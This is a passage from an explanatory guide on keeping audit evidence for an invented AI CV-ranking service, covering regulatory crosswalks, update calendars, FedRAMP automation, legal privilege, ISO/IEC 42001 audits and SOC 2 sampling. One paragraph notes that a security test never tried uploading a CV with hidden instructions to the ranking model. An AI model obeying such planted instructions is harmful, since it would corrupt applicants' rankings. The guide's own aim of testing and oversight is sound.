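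Each record has one owner, even if both companies contribute to it, because co-owners easily assume the other will update it. The employer keeps records 6, 8 and 9 on its own systems, and the vendor can see from the index only that they exist and when they are due.

### One record for several frameworks

The last column of the index is a crosswalk, which links the requirements of several frameworks to the records that answer them. It saves work because the vendor can show the same change approval to an authority, a certification auditor and a SOC 2 examiner. But the record must cover the system, period and version each of them asks about. A SOC 2 examiner looking at 1 September to 28 February needs all the changes from those six months, and an AI Act authority may want the changes over the system's whole life, so ten approvals from October would not be enough for either.

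Record 10 fails on all three counts. Suppose the employer asks whether the ranking service can withstand an attack, and the vendor sends its report of 12 May. For that report, an outside firm tried and failed to break into the vendor's office network, email and website. It did not test the servers that rank applicants or upload a CV with hidden instructions. At the time, the service was running release 2.3 and the SOC 2 period had not begun. A crosswalk that matched records to requirements by the label "security test" would still have marked this one as complete.

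The vendor keeps the May report as evidence about its office network and orders a separate test of the ranking service. Even that test would not show who approved the service or accepted its risks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Part A* warns buyers of governance software that good security tools do not by themselves connect a system's actions to approvals and owners.

*Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* proposes a more detailed crosswalk that would make such a mismatch easier to spot. It breaks the link between a requirement and a record into steps. For age bias, they could be:

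1. Requirement: the provider must reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights.
2. Control objective: the service does not rank older applicants below equally qualified younger ones.
3. Control: the prompt tells the model to disregard graduation years.
4. Evidence specification: a report on T-14, the age-bias test, for the current release, with the upper end of the interval below 1 point.
5. Evidence: the report of 18 August on release 2.4.
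6. Gate: the vendor approves the release only if the evidence meets the specification, and records the decision.

The fourth step matters most because it sets out in advance what would count as proof. If the vendor had listed "a test of the current release's servers and CV upload" as the proof needed for security, nobody could have mistaken the May report for it. The paper develops its method only for the GDPR and the AI Act, so a company would have to add ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 itself.

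Crosswalks go out of date too. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, publishes a list of security outcomes and links them to an older catalogue of controls. According to the change notes in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), the programme changed the links for more than 30 outcomes on 13 October, less than four months after launching the list. A company that copied the links in July would have had an outdated crosswalk by mid-October, even if its own service had not changed.

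### The update calendar

Six records in the index fall due on 1 March 2027. The companies chose the same date because the records depend on each other. For example, the vendor needs new test results to review the risk register. The calendar also covers events that can't wait for a fixed date:

| Event | Records to update | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or filter | Records 1 to 8, 12 and 13 | Before the change goes live |
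| New use, such as ranking staff for promotion | Intended purpose, instructions, risk and impact assessments, tests | Before the first use |
| Incident | Incident record, risk register, affected tests; save the logs | Start the same day |
| Complaint | Complaint record, the applicant's log entry, the relevant test | 10 working days |
| Change of law | Last column of the index, due dates, retention periods | 30 days after publication |

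The first row includes prompts and filters because, as Lowenstein Sandler observes, editing them often changes a system's behaviour more than replacing the model does. The National Law Review notes that on 24 July 2026 the EU published the law that postponed its high-risk rules. The last row would have applied that day. An index from June would have listed an EU declaration of conformity for release 2.4 as a requirement, and the vendor might have spent August preparing one.

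FedRAMP also limits the age of evidence at the time of an application. Its certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026) require a company to have checked its package within the previous seven days, and for one common class of certificate, the independent assessment must be no more than three months old. An assessor can update an older assessment by reviewing what has changed since, unless the assessment is more than nine months old. The CV-ranking vendor could similarly attach a list of later changes to any test report over three months old.

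### A model upgrade, record by record

Suppose the supplier announces on 1 February 2027 that it will retire the June snapshot of Corvid 3 on 2 May. The vendor prepares release 2.5 with a new snapshot. On 22 February it runs the test battery on release 2.5 and on release 2.4, whose tests are due on 1 March. Release 2.5 fails T-14 because the interval around its age gap of 0.9 points extends to 1.2, above the limit of 1. The vendor changes the prompt and tests again on 4 March with new pairs of CVs. The gap is now 0.5 and the interval ends at 0.8. Release 2.5 goes live on 12 April.

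| Record | What changes |
|---|---|
| Supplier's documents | The vendor adds the retirement notice and the new system card, and repeats the questions the supplier refused to answer in July |
| Identity record | New entry for release 2.5, with prompt version 18; the entry for 2.4 stays |
| Test battery | Reports on both runs, including the failure |
| Risk register | The vendor reopens R-07, the entry for age bias; Ines Moreau accepts the remaining risk again on 9 March |
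| Impact assessments | Each company checks its own and adds a dated note, even if nothing changes |
| Instructions | On 11 March the vendor tells employers that scores from the two releases are not comparable |
| Human review test | The employer repeats it with release 2.5 before 12 April |
| Change history | Reason for the switch, reason for the new prompt, and both approvals |
| Decision log | Entries carry the new version; the companies calculate a new normal range for overrides |
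| Daily check | New baseline for the 50 CVs |
| SOC 2 report | Covers the period to 28 February, so it describes release 2.4 |

The access list and the hiring procedure stay as they are. For vacancies that are open on 12 April, the employer could end up comparing one applicant's score from release 2.4 with another's from release 2.5. To prevent this, the vendor can either keep the old release running for those vacancies until 2 May or rescore all the applicants for them.

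The vendor's plan for future changes covers a later snapshot of the same model, but not a new prompt. If the vendor had changed the prompt a year later, when the high-risk rules apply, it would have had to decide whether that unplanned edit was a substantial modification that required a new conformity assessment.

### What software can collect

Software could keep five of the 16 records almost entirely up to date: the component list, the decision log, the daily check, the change history and the access list. It can also run most of the test battery, but people have to decide what the results mean, including whether 27 pairs of CVs with large age gaps are acceptable. People also have to decide whether ranking staff for promotion is a new use.

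A typical collector reads the settings of the running service every night and compares them with the identity record. The log section's example included a new filter that went live on 3 November while the log still listed the old one. A nightly check would have produced a record like this a few hours later:

```
{
  "bundle_id": "B-2026-11-04",
  "requirement_id": "AI Act, Annex IV",
  "control_id": "C-12, settings match the identity record",
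  "system_instance_id": "CV-ranking service, release 2.4",
  "run_id": "nightly-65",
  "artefact_type": "filter settings",
  "expected": "version 6",
  "found": "version 7",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-04T01:00:00Z",
  "producer": "settings checker 1.3",
  "check_result": "fail"
}
```

This format, called JSON, gives each piece of information a name, so another program can find every failed check without reading prose. Most of the names follow the minimum fields in the paper on conformance matrices, which also include the underlying file's location and hash. The paper recommends adding a plain table for human readers. Its design also marks evidence as stale when a later run replaces the material behind it, so the August report on T-14 would lose its "current" status as soon as release 2.5 went live.

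The US government has taken this approach furthest, although for security rather than AI. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes how FedRAMP long relied on static documents and assessments at a single point in time, which struggled to keep up with cloud software. Under a new path called 20x, FedRAMP asks for machine-readable evidence instead. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), 20x stopped being a pilot in June 2026, and the new rules will bind all participants from 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* gives 31 December 2028 as the planned end of existing authorisations on the older path.

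FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires companies in two of the certification classes to check machines every seven or every three days. They must check everything else, such as staff procedures, at least every three months. The rules also treat an outdated description of a control as a vulnerability the company must fix. Under that rule, the wrong filter version in the vendor's log would have counted as a security problem instead of a clerical one.

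FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) separates evidence that a measure exists from evidence that it works. A company first shows that its firewall has rules to block traffic, then that the firewall blocks it. For the CV ranker, the nightly check can show that filter version 7 is installed, but only a test with real layouts can show that it removes dates of birth. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, not just documents or screenshots. They also question the company's engineers about design choices and test the answers, because measurements alone don't explain why a system can fail (FedRAMP's advice to assessors).

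FedRAMP has not automated everything. AWS reports that in the second phase of the pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70 percent of the security outcomes. The final rules recommend, but do not require, an automated method for each outcome in one common class. Some outcomes, such as support from senior management, are hard to measure. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports that critics fear companies will race to satisfy the automation rules without becoming more secure. An AI vendor could do the same by adding hundreds of checks on its servers and none on age bias, since the server checks are easier to write.

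As with AI bills of materials, a correctly formatted file can still be poor evidence, but consistent formats help reviewers. FedRAMP found that reviews in the pilot went significantly faster when companies used consistent data structures, briefly explained what each piece of evidence was for and defined what would count as a failure.

### Who sees what

The vendor can prepare three versions of the file. The public summary is one page with the service's purpose, the current release, the main test results and limits, a contact address and the date of the next review. Customers also receive the identity record, the instructions and summaries of the tests, including the failed first run of T-14. Auditors and authorities can see any part of the full file that their work requires.

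FedRAMP divides its material in a similar way. Its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require companies to publish a description of the service, advice on secure settings, the name of the current assessor and the date of the next quarterly report. Companies keep the detailed evidence in an access-controlled "trust center", and it usually remains their intellectual property. A company that refuses a federal agency access to this evidence must tell FedRAMP within five business days. The CV-ranking vendor could likewise record every refusal and its reason, so that an auditor can see whether the vendor is protecting real secrets or only hiding embarrassing results.

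The prompt is a trade secret because a competitor could easily copy it. Customers can have its fingerprint, while an auditor reads the full text on the vendor's screen. The vendor also leaves the test CVs out of the customers' copy so that they don't leak into a model's training data.

### Privilege and the fear of honest records

In the United States, a company cannot keep a damaging but ordinary business record out of court just by sending it through a lawyer. Privilege protects confidential communications whose purpose is legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because of litigation. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, because the bank had not shown that it would have gone without a similar report if there had been no litigation. Protection can be narrower in the EU,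 where the Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office might take the same view.

The vendor should assume that a court could see its test reports and risk register. It can ask an outside lawyer whether a gap of 0.6 points breaks discrimination law, and keep the answer in a separate, privileged memo. The file then records only that the vendor took legal advice, and the date.

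An honest file can help the other side, as many managers fear, but it can also help the vendor defend itself. A rejected applicant's lawyer would quote the test of 6 August, in which older applicants scored 1.9 points lower. The same file also shows that the vendor changed the prompt, tested it again and launched only after a pass. Without the file, the lawyer could still hire an expert to send pairs of CVs to the service, and the vendor would have no evidence that it had taken care. Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar argument about American discrimination law, under which a company that can't reconstruct how its system reached a decision may struggle to defend that decision.

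The fear is most justified when a company records a serious risk and then does nothing, because the record proves that it knew. The company should reduce the risk or give a reason for accepting it, since deleting the entry would leave applicants just as exposed. Careful wording also helps. A test engineer can report a measurement, such as "older versions scored 1.9 points lower", but isn't qualified to draw a legal conclusion such as "our product discriminates".

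Fear of litigation could also lead companies to test less, so that they have nothing to disclose. The AI Act will make this harder for providers of high-risk systems, because the required documentation includes signed test reports. American federal courts protect companies somewhat by barring plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, although many still admit the investigation that led to the repair.

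### A smaller file for a small deployer

Suppose a hotel with 25 employees uses release 2.4 for about 60 applications a year. The EU's simplified documentation form won't help, because it is for providers. But the hotel can rely on the vendor for most of the technical records, and its own file could consist of:

- the vendor's identity record, instructions and test summary, with the date the hotel received them
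- one page on why the hotel uses the service, with which settings, and who makes the final decision
- a short data protection impact assessment, based on facts from the vendor
- a log export every three months, or a contract under which the vendor keeps the logs
- a list of complaints, problems and cases in which the manager disagreed with the score.

The hotel shouldn't calculate bias statistics from its own applicants. With 60 applications and a handful of hires, it couldn't distinguish any but the most extreme bias from chance. It can, however, have one person carefully read every CV before looking at the score, which the large employer finds difficult. Two calendar reminders a year are enough, plus one whenever the vendor announces a new release. At each reminder, the manager checks that the version in the file is still the one in use and tries to retrieve one old decision from the log.

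## How an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit uses the file

An ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit examines how an organisation manages AI. The auditor starts with the organisation's general rules, then checks the files of individual systems to see whether staff follow those rules. The CV-ranking vendor can therefore use the records it already keeps for release 2.4 for much of the audit.

### What the certificate covers

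ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation, including its structure, roles and planning, that set policies and objectives and the processes for achieving them. A certificate means that an auditor found these arrangements in line with the standard, not that anyone judged a model to be safe or a ranking to be fair.

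Every certificate has a scope. In an invented example, the vendor's could read: "Development, provision and support of the CV-ranking service from the Dublin office, under statement of applicability version 3". This scope excludes the supplier's training of Corvid 3 and the employer's hiring procedure. If the vendor also sold an interview scheduler, the certificate would not cover that product, although a buyer might assume it did.

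Large companies also certify only part of what they do. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to language models, many from other companies. A vendor that rents a model through Bedrock can conclude from the certificate that Amazon has a system for managing the service, but learns nothing about how the developer trained the model. The certificate Microsoft announced in March 2025 covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, so a customer that uses another Microsoft AI product would have to ask about that product separately.

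ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but customers can insist on it. Joe Sigman (2025) of the certification body Schellman reports that Microsoft requires a certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Other companies want one because clients keep sending them questionnaires about AI.

### The clauses and controls that lead to one system

Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard apply to every organisation that wants a certificate. They cover matters such as leadership, staff competence, internal audits and management reviews, and an auditor can check most of this without opening any system's file. Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, which an organisation may include or exclude. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), from a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, lists their numbers and titles. These clauses and controls lead an auditor most directly to the file for release 2.4:

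| Clause or control | What the auditor looks for | Record for release 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 and 8.2, AI risk assessment | A method, and proof that the vendor used it | Risk register, including R-07 on age bias |
| 6.1.4 and 8.4, AI system impact assessment | The effects on applicants, and a date before launch | AI impact assessment |
| A.6.2.3 and A.6.2.7, design and technical documentation | What the system consists of and how it works | Identity record and component list |
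| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Tests, with criteria for passing them | Test battery, including T-14 |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Logging at least while the system is in use | Decision log |
| A.7.5, data provenance | A process for recording where data came from | None in the index |
| A.10.3, suppliers | How the vendor checks what it buys | Model supplier's documents and replies |

Clause 6 requires a method for risk assessment, and clause 8 requires the company to apply it and keep the results. A vendor with an excellent method but an empty risk register would meet only the first requirement. The two clauses treat impact assessment the same way.

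ISO/IEC 42001 regulates the process more than the result. A University of Edinburgh lecture, *Implementation of 42001*, notes that the life-cycle controls leave many details undefined. For example, A.6.2.4 requires the vendor to set criteria for its tests, but the standard doesn't limit the gap between older and younger applicants' scores. The vendor chose a limit of 1 point. If it had chosen 5 points, an auditor could have questioned whether that was consistent with the vendor's own rating of age bias as serious, but couldn't have rejected it for exceeding a figure in the standard.

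### The statement of applicability

The statement of applicability lists the controls that an organisation includes or excludes, with reasons. The organisation first works out which controls its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any. It can also add controls of its own. Two rows of the vendor's statement could look like this:

| Control | Decision | Reason | Where to look |
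|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Included | Without a record of each score, the vendor can't investigate a complaint about age bias | Decision log, since 1 September 2026 |
| A.9.2, processes for responsible use | Excluded | The vendor provides the service, while employers use it under their own hiring procedures | Scope statement; instructions for employers |

An auditor will test the vendor's reason for excluding a control. If the vendor ranked its own job applicants with release 2.4, A.9.2 would apply to it. The vendor's developers also use an AI coding assistant, and the auditor may ask why they need no rules for using it responsibly. The vendor could reply that the assistant is a development tool, which it documents under A.4.4 on tooling. If the auditor isn't satisfied, the vendor has to include the control and issue a new version of the statement of applicability. The employer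 could hardly exclude A.9.2 if it wanted a certificate for its own use of the ranker.

The vendor should keep A.7.5, on data provenance, even though it doesn't train a model, because it uses hundreds of invented CVs to decide whether a release is fit for use. If someone copied these CVs from a website, they might already be in Corvid 3's training data, which would make the test results less reliable.

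### Who may carry out the audit

Unaccredited certificates have caused confusion over ISO/IEC 42001. Sigman describes one organisation that claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final standard was published. To become accredited, a certification body has to let the accreditor review its methods and watch it carry out an audit. The accreditor repeats the assessment every year.

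Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criterion. This standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI to the general standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training at university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI
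- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the last five years.

One year of experience with AI is not much for questioning a bias test. Such an auditor would notice if T-14 were missing, but might accept its average of 0.6 points without asking why 11 of the 27 worst pairs concern warehouse jobs. The standard partly compensates by requiring the team as a whole to understand bias, data quality and impact assessment. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

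Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period until the end of 2027, three audits under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can count instead. Someone who has only audited information security could therefore lead the vendor's audit in early 2027.

A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It can teach a public course if it gives only general information. In *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, Tamura (2025), who also works for Schellman, describes an optional readiness assessment that finds gaps before the audit begins. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certification body to check scope and readiness, but not to recommend solutions or use the check to shorten the audit. If the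 certification body offers to write a missing risk assessment, the vendor should look for another auditor.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask its client which records are too confidential to show the auditors. The vendor might name the prompt and the documents that its model supplier provided in confidence. If the certification body decides that it can't judge the management system without these records, the audit must wait until it and the vendor agree on access. The vendor already lets auditors read the prompt on its screen, but it would need the supplier's permission to show them the documents.

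### Stage 1: the documents

Suppose stage 1 of the vendor's audit is on 19 January 2027. According to Tamura, this stage usually lasts one or two days and covers the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the statement of applicability. The auditor checks whether the company has designed a complete system and is ready for stage 2.

The auditor compares the statement of applicability with the index of the evidence file. The statement includes A.7.5, but the index has no record of where data came from. Tamura calls such a gap an "area of concern", which can become a formal nonconformity if it remains at stage 2. The vendor writes a procedure and a two-page record before stage 2. The record states who wrote each set of test CVs, when and from what material, and includes the supplier's answer that Corvid 3's training data came from "public and licensed sources".

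Stage 2 typically takes place four to 12 weeks after stage 1. If more than six months pass, the company may have to repeat stage 1, because the documents may no longer describe what it does.

Stage 2 took from three to more than nine days in Tamura's account, and from one to three weeks in Sigman's. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body and also a certifier, calculates audit time first from the number of people who work on AI throughout its life cycle, then adjusts it for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. The vendor is small, but it should expect a longer audit than a company of the same size that uses AI to sort invoices.

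### Stage 2: from policy to record

On 16 March 2027 the auditor asks for the vendor's inventory of AI systems, which contains the CV ranker and the coding assistant. The standard has no separate control with the title "inventory". NIST matched the inventory in its own risk framework to the controls on documenting data, tools, computing and staff. The auditor picks the ranker because its mistakes can cost people jobs, and traces one promise through the vendor's documents:

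1. **Policy.** The AI policy, which managing director Ines Moreau signed, promises to test every change for unfair treatment before it reaches applicants.
2. **Procedure.** The test rules require the full battery before a new model, prompt or filter goes live.
3. **Risk.** R-07 in the risk register names age bias and refers to T-14.
4. **Test.** The report of 18 August 2026 covers release 2.4 with filters version 6, and the result is within the limit.
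5. **Change.** The change history shows that filters version 7 went live on 3 November. The head of engineering approved it, but the file contains no test report from before that date.

The next full battery ran on 22 February 2027, when the regular tests were due. By then, the service had spent 111 days processing about 12,000 applications with a filter that nobody had tested as a whole. Release 2.4 passed with the new filter, so there is no sign that it harmed anyone. The auditor still records a nonconformity, because the vendor broke its own rule and was only lucky that this caused no apparent harm.

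An auditor could have found the same problem by tracing in the opposite direction. Starting from a rejected applicant's December log entry, the auditor would have looked up the filter version, seen that the log gave the wrong one and asked for the test. Starting from the policy is a quicker way to find promises that nobody keeps, but starting from a decision is better for finding practices that no policy mentions, such as the bulk command that rejected applicants without a recruiter's confirmation.

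The vendor has only one product, so its auditor will certainly read the ranker's file. A bank could have 60 AI systems in scope. If its auditor read six files chosen at random, each system would have a one-in-ten chance of selection. Auditors usually favour risky systems, but even a careful auditor can miss a CV ranker that the inventory describes as "office software".

### Findings

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classifies a nonconformity as major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and as minor otherwise. The untested filter would probably be a minor nonconformity because the vendor tested its other changes. It would be major if most changes had gone live without tests, because the vendor would then have a written procedure that it didn't follow in practice.

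Testing the filter fixes the immediate problem, but the vendor must also take corrective action, which ISO/IEC 42001 defines as removing the cause of a nonconformity and preventing it from happening again. The vendor finds that its engineers thought of the filter as ordinary software, and changes its release tool so that no filter can go live without a test report number. The certification body can accept a credible plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but it must verify the correction of a major one before it issues a certificate.

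Auditors may also record opportunities for improvement, which the company is free to ignore. For example, the auditor could note that the vendor's staff type version numbers into the log by hand. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor may not recommend a particular product to automate this.

Audit reports are confidential, so outsiders know about common nonconformities mainly from what auditors choose to publish. The clearest example is Gierl's observation that providers often cannot produce a documented bias analysis. The vendor's T-14 would address this. Tamura warns companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to extend their risk assessment to effects on people and society, which suggests that some arrive with a list of security risks and little about the people their AI affects. Sigman advises companies to complete an internal audit and deal with its findings before they invite a certification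 body, and a new company may well have skipped this step. These are impressions from one audit firm, which earns money both from preparing clients for audits and from auditing them, and they don't show how common each failing is.

### The certificate and the next three years

The auditors recommend whether to certify the vendor, but other people at the certification body decide. If they approve, the certificate must name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it doesn't authorise labelling products or services. The vendor may advertise that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not put an "ISO 42001" badge on the CV ranker.

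A buyer who sees the certificate should ask for that version of the statement, because the certificate doesn't list the excluded controls. If the company treats the statement as confidential, the buyer knows only the scope.

The certificate lasts three years. Suppose the vendor receives it on 20 April 2027:

| When | Audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2028 | First surveillance | Operation, evaluation and improvement (clauses 8 to 10), and a sample of controls |
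| By April 2029 | Second surveillance | The same clauses, and other controls |
| Before 20 April 2030 | Recertification | The whole management system again |

A surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, according to Tamura. The auditor will check whether the release tool now blocks untested filters. If the vendor has not maintained its system, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

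By the first surveillance audit, the vendor will have replaced the release that the auditor examined. Release 2.5 goes live on 12 April 2027, eight days before the certificate is issued, and release 3.0 follows in January 2028. The certificate remains valid throughout, even if no auditor has examined either release. This is reasonable for a certificate about management, because a company that tests and records its changes properly should do the same for the next release. However, a customer who wants to know whether release 3.0 ranks older applicants fairly needs the latest report on T-14.

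### Why the certificate does not establish conformity with the AI Act

The vendor cannot use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prove that the CV ranker complies with the EU AI Act. The Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, and the provider has to meet them even if it judges them unnecessary in its own risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the vendor set its own objectives and exclude controls. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard.

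They produced EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. On 14 October, the EU cited the standard in its Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove that the provider's quality management system falls short.

EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, Article 17 on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". The vendor still has to show that the ranker meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, logging and human oversight, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards.

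The two management standards also have different aims. According to CMS, the draft of EN 18286 defined quality as compliance with regulation and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality management aims to satisfy customers. A ranker that halves recruiters' work but overlooks applicants over 50 would be of poor quality by the draft's definition, even if the employer were delighted with it. The draft allowed companies to build the requirements into an existing quality system for their sector, but only if they added all of the new standard's controls.

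The names of the standards can mislead buyers. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, shows that Europe also adopted the international standard unchanged in 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001. "EN" means only that it is a European standard. The presumption of conformity depends on a citation in the Official Journal under the AI Act, so a vendor that advertises an "EN-certified" management system may have only an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

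The vendor can still reuse much of its work. Before it signs the declaration for release 3.0, it has to verify its quality management system as part of its self-assessment. Its test procedure, internal audits and new release tool will all help. It will also need a written strategy for complying with the Act, a plan for monitoring the service after sale and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, all of which Article 17 explicitly requires. The employer can't use EN 18286 in the same way, because Article 17 applies to providers. It could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its use of the ranker, and its auditor would then ask for records of what its recruiters did.

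## How a SOC 2 examination uses the file, and the AI criteria being added

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed public accountant tests whether a company's controls over a service meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The CV-ranking vendor can reuse much of the evidence it showed its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, but the accountant looks at particular controls over a fixed period, which for the vendor's first report runs from 1 September 2026 to 28 February 2027.

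### The five categories

Almost every SOC 2 report covers security. The company decides whether to add any of the other four categories.

| Category | Number of criteria | What it could cover for the CV-ranking service |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 | Outsiders can't break in, and staff have only the access they need |
| Availability | 3 more | Recruiters can reach the ranking when the vendor has promised they can |
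| Processing integrity | 5 more | Every CV gets a score, from the right version and on time |
| Confidentiality | 2 more | The employer's unpublished vacancies stay secret |
| Privacy | 18 more | The vendor collects, uses and deletes applicants' data as promised |

The criteria are general, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. For example, criterion CC8.1 requires a company to test and approve changes before putting them into use. The vendor meets it by requiring the full test battery to run first.

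What the criteria require also depends on what the company has promised. Processing integrity covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, judged against the company's objectives. If the vendor has promised only that each CV will get a score within ten minutes, a ranking that favours younger applicants could still pass. The vendor chose to cover only security in its first report, so its accountant won't examine the ten-minute promise.

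### Type 1, Type 2 and the parts of a report

Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* distinguishes two types of report. A Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed as of a specific date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to 12 months.

A Type 1 report dated 1 October 2026 would have shown nothing wrong with the vendor's rule on testing changes. The vendor broke that rule on 3 November, when it switched to version 7 of its filters without running the test battery. Only a Type 2 report could include this failure. New companies often start with a Type 1 report because they don't yet have months of records.

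A Type 2 report normally contains:

- the accountant's opinion
- management's assertion that its description is accurate and its controls meet the criteria
- a description of the system
- the accountant's tests of each control, with the results
- sometimes, further information from management that the accountant has not examined.

A Type 1 report leaves out the tests of how controls operated.

The system description shows how much of an AI product the examination covered. It also lists the controls that customers have to operate, known as complementary user entity controls. The vendor's description would include the employer's duty to have a recruiter open every application. The accountant doesn't test whether recruiters do this, so the two rejections without a recruiter's confirmation would not count against the vendor.

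The description can also leave out a supplier's controls, which accountants call the carve-out method. The vendor would almost certainly use this method for the company that rents it the Corvid 3 language model, because that company is unlikely to let a small customer's accountant test its controls. The report would then cover how the vendor checks its supplier, but not how the supplier runs or trains the model.

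Customers often read only the opinion, which can be favourable even if some tests failed. This can happen if other controls made up for a failure, or if it was too small to prevent the company from meeting the criterion. The accountant lists each failure as an exception, and management can add a response. The employer should therefore read the test results first. It will need to request the full report, because SOC 2 reports are for customers and others who know the service. The public version, a SOC 3 report, leaves out the detailed tests.

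### The records an accountant would sample

The accountant starts with complete lists of what happened during the six months and picks items from them. For the CV-ranking service, with some further invented details, the tests could look like this:

| Area | Records from September to February | What the accountant checks | Problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (CC6.2, CC6.3) | Access reviews of 1 October and 1 January; four people who joined or left | Whether each account matches a current job | An engineer who left on 27 November could open the prompt until 4 December |
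| Changes (CC8.1) | 40 changes to the service and its servers | Whether someone tested and approved each change before it went live | Filters version 7 had an approval but no test |
| Monitoring (CC7.2) | 300 alerts from the servers | Whether an engineer looked into each alert and recorded the outcome | Log storage filled up for 40 minutes, but no alert went off |
| Suppliers (CC9.2) | The vendor's review of Corvid 3's supplier | Whether the vendor read the supplier's replies and acted on the gaps | The supplier's own SOC 2 report ended in March 2026 |
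| Processing integrity, if included | 20,000 applications | Whether every application got a score | Eight CVs without readable text never got one |

The accountant would check the access records for people who have left and look for people who approved their own work. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists both issues among the AICPA's 2022 revisions. Having one person do the work and another approve it is hard for a small vendor. If the head of engineering writes an urgent fix at night, nobody else qualified to approve it may be awake. Someone could review the fix the next morning, as long as the vendor's procedure allows this and the record shows that the review took place.

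Sampling the 300 alerts could reveal one that an engineer ignored, but not the missing storage alert, because no alert exists to sample. To find that gap, the accountant would have to compare the log with another source or ask how the vendor would notice that logging had stopped.

A company may also use AI to operate its controls. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* includes this among the uses that accountants need to understand. If the vendor used a language model to sort its server alerts and close the harmless ones, the accountant would need to know how often the model closed a serious alert.

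### How often a sample misses a failing control

Suppose each server alert has a 5 percent chance of going unchecked. The chance that 25 randomly chosen alerts include no failure is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. With 60 alerts it is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. The same calculation for other failure rates gives:

| How often the control fails | Chance that 25 samples find no failure | Chance that 60 samples find no failure |
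|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Almost zero |

Accountants often use samples of about 25 for controls that operate many times a day, although the attestation standards don't fix a number. A sample that size will nearly always include a failure if the control fails 20% of the time, but usually won't if it fails 1% of the time. Even the lower rate could matter if each failure exposes thousands of CVs.

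One failure among 25 tested items is a 4 percent failure rate in the sample, but the control's true failure rate could be as high as 18 percent at 95 percent confidence. The accountant may test more items, look for another control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the control did not work.

The calculation is different for short lists. Only one of the vendor's 40 changes, the filter, went live untested. If the accountant samples 25 of the 40, there is a 15 in 40 chance, or about 38 percent, that the sample misses it. Checking all 40 would take perhaps another hour or two and remove the uncertainty.

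The vendor must tell its accountant about the untested filter, even if the accountant's sample would miss it. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 auditor recorded the untested filter on 16 March 2027, before the SOC 2 report is due in April, and accountants require management to confirm in writing that it has disclosed the control failures it knows about.

Accountants often test an automated control just once, because ordinary software does the same thing every time until someone changes it. This is reasonable for a setting that stops engineers from deleting log entries, but a language model can give the same CV different scores on different runs, so one correct score would show very little.

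### What a clean report leaves open

A clean report on security doesn't show the employer whether the ranking service treats older applicants fairly, picks suitable people, uses a model trained on sound data or behaves consistently.

*AI Accuracy*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, argues that System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to validate AI accuracy, bias or model oversight. But KPMG lists model reliability, bias and explainability as matters that may be relevant to SOC reports. Whether a report covers them depends largely on what the company has promised and which controls it asks the accountant to examine.

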